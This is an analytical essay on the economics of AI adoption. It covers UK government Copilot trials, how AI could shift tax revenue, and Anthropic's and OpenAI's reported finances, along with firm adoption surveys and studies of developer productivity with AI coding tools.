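The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) finding that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. A council for sharing lessons across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department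 told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. GAO argues that better staffing would speed up adoption. It might, but the Pentagon could also deploy AI systems unchecked if it has too few people to check them.

### The British Copilot trials

The best evidence on what governments gain from using AI comes from British trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Departments already used these programs, so they avoided much of the usual work of connecting a new system.

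In the largest civil service trial, 20,000 employees of 12 organisations had Microsoft 365 Copilot licences from October to December 2024. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Users had chosen a range in a survey, and the researchers used the middle of each range, except the top one, "more than an hour", which they counted as 60 minutes. The report warned that people had estimated their own savings and that readers should consider what such numbers are worth, though a minister called the methodology "robust" in a statement published by UK Parliament (2025).

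Only 7,115 people answered the survey. If the other licence holders saved nothing, the average saving falls to about nine minutes. The true average is probably between that and the reported figure, since people who rarely use a tool have less reason to respond.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in this trial and also ran its own evaluation of 1,000 licences. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports that licence holders averaged only 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for a user to save 26 minutes a day.

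The department asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and estimating how long it would have taken without Copilot. It analysed 300 diaries. The researchers counted time as lost if someone did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because Copilot was available. They also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do short set tasks, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

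| Task | Hours saved, from diaries | Hours saved, after adjustment | Minutes taken in the test, with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 | 25.0 and 20.6 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 | 10.8 and 18.5 | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.6 and 41.6 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.5 and 7.7 | 4.3 and 4 |

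People using Copilot summarised reports much faster and more accurately. They made presentations faster, but with many more mistakes. They analysed data more slowly and less accurately, although staff reported large time savings on data analysis in their diaries. With so few people in each group, differences in skill could explain some of this. The adjustment to the diaries may be too harsh, because a task that staff do only because they have Copilot can still be useful, such as writing up a meeting that would otherwise go unrecorded.

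The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The evaluation may have missed a gain, because measuring productivity was not one of its main aims and it collected little data on the subject.

Later trials used better comparisons and found smaller time savings. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without licences. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day after adjusting for job, grade, enthusiasm for AI and other differences. But users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and there were no measurements from before the trial. The tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 licences at random, which removes much of the bias from how users were chosen. It estimated a saving of 2 to 3 percent of the working week, or about 12 minutes a day, after correcting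 for uneven use and for who answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The trials covered different jobs, so better methods may not explain the whole decline from 26 minutes to 12. All three figures rely on self-reported time.

Governments have bought AI tools without waiting for firmer evidence. Microsoft says that nine of the 12 organisations in the first trial kept their licences. HMRC bought 32,000 licences and planned to have 50,000 in 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. In June 2026 England's health service announced licences for 505,000 staff after a trial with more than 30,000. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* claims an average saving of 43 minutes a day but does not explain how the trial measured it. Public bodies can evidently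 adopt AI quickly when an existing supplier offers it as an addition to software they already have.

Governments can take longer to evaluate an AI tool than to adopt it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) describes a trial of a language-model tool that the department had built, and it appeared 18 months after the trial ended. By then the government had replaced the department.

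### Why saved minutes may not become savings

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can differ from the change in output. A civil servant who drafts a briefing 30 minutes faster may spend that time on other work, on training or, as some business department staff said, on a lunchtime walk. If the draft contains mistakes, a colleague may spend 30 minutes correcting them.

Official statistics can also miss real improvements. For services such as defence, which have no sales and no obvious unit of output, statisticians often assume that output grows in line with spending on staff and equipment. Measured productivity then cannot rise, even if the service improves.

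Saving staff time also does not automatically save the government money. Suppose a department employs 1,000 people at £50,000 each and Copilot saves each of them 26 minutes a day. That is 5.9 percent of their working time, worth £2.9 million a year. If licences cost a hypothetical £200 each, the department's spending still rises by £200,000 unless it employs fewer people or avoids hiring. It may instead use the time to shorten its queues, which helps the public but does not save the treasury money.

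At the same assumed cost per person, saving 26 minutes a day for each of Britain's roughly 500,000 full-time civil servants would be worth about £1.5 billion a year. For all six million or so public employees, many of whom teach, nurse or drive instead of writing documents, it would be worth about £18 billion. AI office assistants of the kind tested in 2024 therefore could not save £45 billion, even if all the time saved reduced spending. Better AI might do whole jobs instead of parts of them, but governments would then have to redesign services and move or dismiss staff, which unions and voters can resist.

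### Taxing the income

A government that uses no AI can still gain by taxing those who do, but whether its revenue rises depends on what it taxes. Suppose a firm replaces workers paid a total of 100 with an AI system that does the same work for 40. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that the firm keeps its prices unchanged, the AI seller's entire fee is profit, and the displaced workers find no other jobs.

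| | Before AI | AI seller pays tax at home | AI seller books its profit abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages of 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on the firm's extra profit of 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tax on the seller's profit of 40 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Work that cost 100 now costs 40, but tax revenue falls by a third, or by 60 percent if the seller books its profit abroad. Unemployment benefits would strain the government's budget further.

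The result changes if the workers find new jobs. If the seller pays tax at home, tax revenue recovers once the workers earn a combined 33. If it doesn't, they have to earn 60. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices by 60, its extra profit disappears, along with the tax on it, but customers have 60 more to spend elsewhere. If that spending creates jobs paying 60, taxes on wages bring in 18. Many past inventions have led to new jobs in this way, but that would not happen if AI could also do the new jobs for less.

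The example roughly applies to the United States, where individual income tax and payroll taxes brought in about 85 percent of federal revenue in 2024 and corporate income tax about a tenth. Countries that import AI are in a weaker position. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, but the country where a company books its profit usually collects first, then the parent company's country, and the countries where its customers are get little.

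In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what governments could tax as AI displaces workers. In the first of two stages, people still consume most of what the economy produces, and they suggest that taxes on consumption could then become the main source of revenue. Such a tax applies to money when people spend it, whether they earned it as wages or dividends. It is also due where the buyer lives, so a seller can't avoid it by moving its profit. It usually takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend more of what they earn, though a government can return part of the revenue to everyone as a cash payment.

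In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and also use a growing share of it, for instance to build more data centres. A tax on human consumption would miss much of this economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more trees now leaves fewer to grow. If AI capital grows by 20 percent a year, taking 10 units of it in tax today leaves about 21 fewer units in four years. How much to tax depends on how much people value income now over income later. Nothing like this second stage exists yet, so this analysis is more useful for thinking about the distant future than for planning near-term budgets.

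Taxing compute looks simpler because a few companies own most of the large data centres, but the tax falls on a tool of production regardless of how much profit the tool brings. In the example, a compute tax of 20 would raise the cost of the AI system from 40 to 60, and the firm would still buy it. If the system cost 90 before tax, the same tax would raise its cost to 110, and the firm would keep paying wages of 100 instead. The government would then collect no compute tax, and the economy would spend 10 more than necessary on the same work. Companies could also avoid the tax by building their next data centres in another country.

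### Stakes, funds and export charges

A government that owns part of a company shares in its profits without a new tax. In August 2025 the American government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants Intel was already due to receive. By the end of the year the shares were worth over 50 percent more. The government can spend that gain only if it sells shares or Intel resumes the dividends it suspended in 2024.

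A country without AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones. Norway has invested its oil revenue in a fund that owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and its government aims to spend around 3 percent of the fund's value a year. A fund following this rule would need to hold 600, six times the original annual wage bill, to replace the 18 of revenue lost in the example where the seller is abroad. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect from AI, so a fund that buys late makes an unusual gain only if AI companies earn more than investors expected.

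The United States has also tried to charge for exports. In August 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips, a weaker design made for China, in return for export licences. Nvidia said that month that the government had published no rule to put the charge into effect. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips in the next quarter if political obstacles eased, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia sold about $50 million of them that quarter, partly because the Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying them. A 15 percent charge on those sales would have raised about $7.5 million.

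In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales. America's constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the next month the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the licences for these sales, so the government had collected nothing from them by then. The tariff could raise billions if China allowed large purchases, but it would also give the government a financial interest in exports it had restricted on national security grounds.

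### Ding's argument for diffusion

Governments can claim a share of the income from AI through taxes and ownership stakes. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's power depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it invented the technology or dominates the industry that sells it. He contrasts this with the common view that a country rises by capturing a new industry's profits before its rivals do.

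Ding tests the two views on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he attributes Britain's lead more to the spread of iron machinery through many trades than to its cotton industry, and he says a large supply of skilled mechanics helped that spread. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. American firms in many industries had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third, Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors by the late 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding's explanation is that America trained more software and computer engineers, so computers spread further through the rest of its economy.

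On this account, a government gains most by training many competent users and helping ordinary firms adopt AI, even if another country has the best model. This fits evidence that rich and poor countries now differ more in how much they use a technology than in when they receive it. But with only three cases, we can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of other differences between the countries. The United States also had a huge home market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan had a banking crisis in the 1990s.

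A more basic objection is that Ding explains economic power over several decades, while a military advantage may need very little diffusion. The United States used two atomic bombs in August 1945, when no factory or household was using nuclear energy. A state might similarly gain a large advantage without millions of trained users, either from one AI system that finds weaknesses in its rivals' computer networks or from a single laboratory that uses AI to speed up its research.

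Ding has a partial reply in *Engines of Power*, where he and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity changed warfare gradually and through many uses, and say they expect AI to do the same. The atomic bomb also depended on the earlier spread of industrial skills, because the project employed more than 100,000 people and relied on chemical and engineering firms that already knew how to build on a huge scale. The Soviet Union, a much poorer country, tested its own bomb four years after the United States. Whether an AI lead would last longer depends on how quickly rivals could copy the system, and on whether its owner could first use it to do something they could not reverse.

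## What sellers of AI earn

A government can tax or own a share of AI profits only if AI companies make a profit. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before selling shares to the public. It filed a later version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November, and its shares began trading two days later. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

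### Anthropic's accounts

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and, for the third quarter, from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 | 1,531 |
| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 | 8,309 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 | 41,965 |
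| January–June 2026 | 16,286 | 693 | 80,748 |
| July–September 2026 | 16,956 | 567 | 23,290 |

The net losses are so large mainly because Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. Suppose a company owes a lender shares worth $1 billion and the share price triples. The company now owes shares worth $3 billion, so its accountants record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no money. Such charges made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. They matter to the other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company, but the operating loss is a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable.

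Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. In the first half of 2026 it cost nearly $9 billion, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Revenue grew much faster, so computing costs relative to revenue fell from about 200 percent to 55 percent.

The improvement then partly reversed. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48 percent of revenue, and that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. The nine-month totals imply that computing cost about 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, when the company lost money again. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as explaining that it had rented $5 billion of computing at short notice,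 which costs much more than a long contract, and had taken a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026).

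The results for 2026 are unaudited, but they are more credible than a leak or a press release because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus.

### Run rate and revenue

Before the prospectus, outsiders mostly judged Anthropic by its run rate, which scales up recent revenue, often one month's, to a full year. Press reports put it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but the company booked $4.59 billion in revenue that year. Both figures can be right because its sales grew during the year. A run rate of $9 billion means revenue of about $750 million in the latest month, while Anthropic took in about $2 billion in the last quarter and less in each quarter before it. A business whose sales grow by about 16 percent a month ends the year with a run rate nearly double its revenue for that year.

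In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a revenue run rate of $81 billion a year, or about $6.75 billion a month (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). If revenue stayed at that level throughout the fourth quarter, Anthropic would book roughly $53 billion in 2026. It would book $81 billion in 2027 if revenue stayed flat, but flat revenue would be surprising for a company whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

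### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI has postponed listing its shares until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its latest results come from journalists who spoke to unnamed people or saw documents prepared for investors, not from published, audited accounts. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which collects these reports, OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Even on this adjusted measure, it was spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. One reason is that most people use ChatGPT for free. About 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses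 Mount* (2026). More than a billion don't pay, though OpenAI has begun to show advertisements.

OpenAI and Anthropic count some sales differently, which makes their revenues hard to compare. In September 2026, reports put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion, but *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure was an attempt to count sales as Anthropic does. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. Both methods follow American accounting rules, and the choice does not change profit. If the ratio of 70 to 50 held for the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, much closer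 to Anthropic's $17 billion.

OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below what the company had expected for the quarter. People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Even with a flat run rate of $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in the third, because its sales rose during the third quarter.

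### Whether each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei has argued that annual accounts make the business of building models look worse than it is, because they set the revenue from one model against the cost of training the next. He gave a simplified example in a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Leaving aside the cost of running the models, it works like this:

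| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost to train, yet the company's losses grow every year. If the last model cost *C* and the next costs *k* times as much, the company's result for the year is

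2*C* − *kC* = (2 − *k*)*C*.

If the next model costs ten times as much as the last (*k* = 10), the company loses eight times the cost of the last model. It breaks even when *k* is 2 and makes a profit when *k* is lower. On this account, the company loses money because it chooses to invest in costlier models, and it could end the losses by increasing that spending more slowly.

Dwarkesh Patel has objected that a developer who stopped training new models would soon lose its profit margin on the old one, because customers would move to a rival's better model or a cheaper copy. Suppose the $1 billion model in the example brings in $2 billion evenly over a year. If rivals match it after six months and drive the price down to the cost of running it, the model earns $1 billion and only breaks even. If they match it after three months, it loses $500 million. Amodei's account therefore depends on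 how long a model stays ahead. Patel is also right that a company can't treat the next model as optional if its current profits depend on having one, so the cost of training it is closer to a regular operating expense than to an investment in expansion.

Anthropic's computing totals are not detailed enough to tell whether any particular model earned back its training cost. But they show that in one quarter the company covered all its operating expenses, including whatever it was spending on the next model, which is a stronger result than Amodei's argument requires. OpenAI's autumn sales are a small test of Patel's objection. They stopped growing immediately after it released a disappointing model, which supports him, but they did not fall. However, this period lasted only two months, and some customers may have been tied to subscriptions. OpenAI was also still planning new models, so its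 sales don't show what would happen to a developer that had stopped developing them.

### Who keeps the gain

A seller's profit is usually a small part of the benefit from a new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total benefit of their innovations, while consumers received most of the rest. He inferred this from data on profits and productivity in American business from 1948 to 2001. He put the innovator's initial share at about 7 percent and assumed that competition wore away about a fifth of it each year. For a benefit that lasts indefinitely, with future money discounted at 9 percent a year, those two figures give

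0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent figure measures only profit above a normal return on investment, so sellers' revenue can be a much larger share of the benefit. The figure is also an average over the whole economy, and exceptional companies have captured a far larger share.

Investors seem to expect Anthropic to be an exception. Its prospectus cites the research firm IDC's estimate that AI's economic impact will total $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic thinks is probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If IDC's "impact" meant the same as Nordhaus's total benefit, the innovators' 2.2 percent share would be about $500 billion, split among all of them. The share sale valued Anthropic alone at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn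 valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That price makes sense only if investors expect large profits after 2031, a far larger benefit than IDC does, or an unusually large share for Anthropic.

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors often lose the profits to others because of two things: how easily the invention can be copied, and who owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales networks and other things needed to bring it to customers. These assets differ from the complementary investments that users make in training and new procedures. If copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the scarce assets. One of Teece's examples is EMI, a British company that launched the first commercial CT scanner in the early 1970s. General Electric and other larger rivals, which had better sales and service networks in American hospitals, copied and improved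 the machine, and EMI left the business within about eight years of entering the American market.

Anthropic depends on other companies for similar assets. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for customers. Anthropic also buys computing from them. When it ran short of computing in the third quarter, it had to pay high prices, as Teece's theory would predict for a company that doesn't own the scarce asset. It now plans to buy some chips, but it will still need other companies to make them.

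Sellers also risk having their models copied. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, based on revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months. According to Mint's article, these customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. Some of the revenue may therefore have come from rivals using Claude to reduce Anthropic's lead.

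Competition has made a given level of AI ability much cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. The cheapest of these models cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Companies that want the newest model save less, because sellers can set a new price for each new model and harder tasks use more tokens.

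Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers of closed models can charge. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In late 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. The methods differ too much to prove that the gap narrowed that fast, but even a year is short compared with the 20 years a patent lasts.

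The most a customer will pay for a closed model is the cost of running an open one plus the value of whatever the closed model does better. Suppose an open model fixes a software bug for $2, but a programmer paid $100 an hour then spends half an hour correcting its work. A closed model that needs no correction is worth up to $52 per fix. If a newer open model cuts the correction to three minutes, the closed model is worth only $7. A developer can therefore charge a lot for a modest lead in demanding work, while its prices for simpler work fall towards the cost of computing.

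So far, falling prices have slowed Anthropic's revenue growth only a little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so the price cuts reduced its growth by about a tenth. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 to 47 percent, more because usage grew more slowly than because prices fell. Price pressure may increase, since OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively and in October introduced a model at half the price of two others in its range.

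### Whether other uses will pay as quickly

Anthropic's annual revenue grew from $41 million to several billion within three years, while most executives still saw no effect on their own firms' productivity. This is strong evidence that sellers of a new technology don't always have to wait decades for substantial sales. But Anthropic is one of the most successful sellers, so its growth doesn't show how quickly the average AI product makes money.

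Anthropic's success also owes a lot to software development. The Wall Street Journal partly credits the company's coding tool for its overtaking OpenAI in sales. Programmers can adopt AI quickly because they already work on computers, can often test its output within minutes and rarely need a regulator's permission to use it. A hospital that wants AI to read scans without a doctor has none of these advantages. Fast sales in coding are therefore weak evidence about how soon AI will earn money in medicine, transport or construction.

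Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. Concentration alone doesn't make that revenue less real, but revenue can overstate what final users are willing to pay if investors subsidize the customers. In 2025, press reports named two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, among Anthropic's largest customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up collects $100 from programmers and pays an AI developer $120 to serve them, with investors covering the difference. The developer books $120, but the programmers have shown only that they will pay $100. If the investors stop paying, the start-up must raise its prices or buy less. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue depends on such subsidies.

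The customer base is also growing broader. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. The company also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Firms that were only experimenting would be unlikely to increase their spending that much, but the increase doesn't prove that they profited from what they bought. Much of the growth also seems to have come from customers using Claude more, which can happen without AI spreading to many new firms.

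The latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion a year, though the two companies count some sales differently. That is about 0.1 percent of world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025. If their revenue grew tenfold, it would still be only about 1 percent of that output. Selling to new industries may not require a new model each time, because the same model can write code and read invoices. OpenAI is already trying this with a version of ChatGPT for investment banks. Sales to these banks will grow quickly if the banks can use it within their existing routines, and more slowly if they first have to reorganise their work.

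## What firms gain from using AI

The revenue of companies that sell AI doesn't show whether their customers gain more than they pay. The share of firms using AI is also unclear. It ranges from 18 to 89 percent across surveys from late 2025 and 2026, mostly because the surveys count different things.

### Counting the users

The lowest figure for AI use comes from the U.S. Census Bureau, which counts every firm once, whatever its size. Allen (2026), who compared it with two other American surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, notes that 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI the most. In spring 2026, 37 percent of these large firms used AI, compared with at most about 20 percent of all firms (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least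 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

The AI adoption rate depends on whether firms or workers are counted. Suppose 99 firms have ten employees each, one firm has 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work at a firm that uses it. If one in five of the large firm's employees use it themselves, the rate among workers is about 10 percent.

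Weighting by firm size explains only part of the disagreement. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent after weighting firms by employment. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's November 2025 survey of executives, which was also weighted by employment, the figure was 78 percent. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the unweighted Census figure and Atlanta's. Allen suggests that executives may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not, and about a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Allen also suggests that some Census respondents may have ignored minor uses, and that executives may feel pressure to report that their firms are keeping up.

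The reported share of firms using AI almost doubled when the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025, according to TechInformed. In manufacturing, it rose by 159 percent. The old question asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only for marketing could answer no. The new question asks about "any of its business functions". Under the new wording, the national rate grew much more gradually, from about 18 percent in November 2025 to just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

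The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people around the world in May and June. Of these, 89 percent said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, though such companies are a tiny fraction of all firms. McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use several times since 2017, when it counted only firms that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale.

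| What the survey counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any function | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
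| Firms that use AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The figures for workers come from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In 2024 they argued that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. About 40 percent of American adults were using it by then. Personal computers had reached about 20 percent three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet had reached about the same share after two years.

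Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this comparison ignores cost and hours of use. A family that bought a computer in 1984 spent a lot of money on it and probably used it often, but someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe also counts as a user. Measured by hours, they argued, generative AI may have spread more slowly than computers did. Later results partly support them. The share of American workers who used generative AI rose from 31 to 41 percent in the year to November 2025, but the share of those users who used it daily stayed at about 29 percent. People may well have tried generative AI sooner than any earlier technology, but a firm's gain depends more on how much its staff use it and what for.

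### More code, but fewer extra products

Software development offers the best evidence on what firms gain from AI, because developers adopted it early and their tools record their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the product. The developers used Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

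The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared how developers' output changed after they started using it with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when developers started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46 percent by April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, which could be due to chance, though these methods tend to understate a gain that grows over time.

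The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by 44 percent in projects started since 2022, but in older projects it rose by only 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

The extra output was cheap, if it was useful. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, a developer who would have made 30 pull requests without it made about 14 more that month, at roughly $61 each. At a hypothetical salary cost of $15,000 a month, the original 30 would cost $500 each. But He and colleagues had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers.

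Much of the extra work fell to reviewers. Pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The company made up the difference mainly with AI reviewers, which by the end examined 84 percent of pull requests. Humans reviewed 68 percent, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. But serious flaws can take longer to appear, so part of the gain may have come from checking less carefully.

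He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Early in 2025, a METR trial found that AI made experienced developers 19 percent slower on mature open-source projects. Practice, newer code and better models may each explain part of the difference between the two results, but the company's use of AI was growing so steadily that He and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of any new model.

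In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether more code leads to more software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

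| What the researchers counted | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits, which are saved sets of edits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases, which are packaged versions for users | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people, who still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code *x* and human effort *h* have equal weight, that elasticity gives an output of

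*y* = (½*x*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays fixed, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent. Even unlimited code would add only a tiny fraction more. These figures assume that the two inputs have equal weights, but in general a better code-writing model soon stops helping unless it also saves effort at the later stages. Automated review saves that effort if it catches enough of the mistakes.

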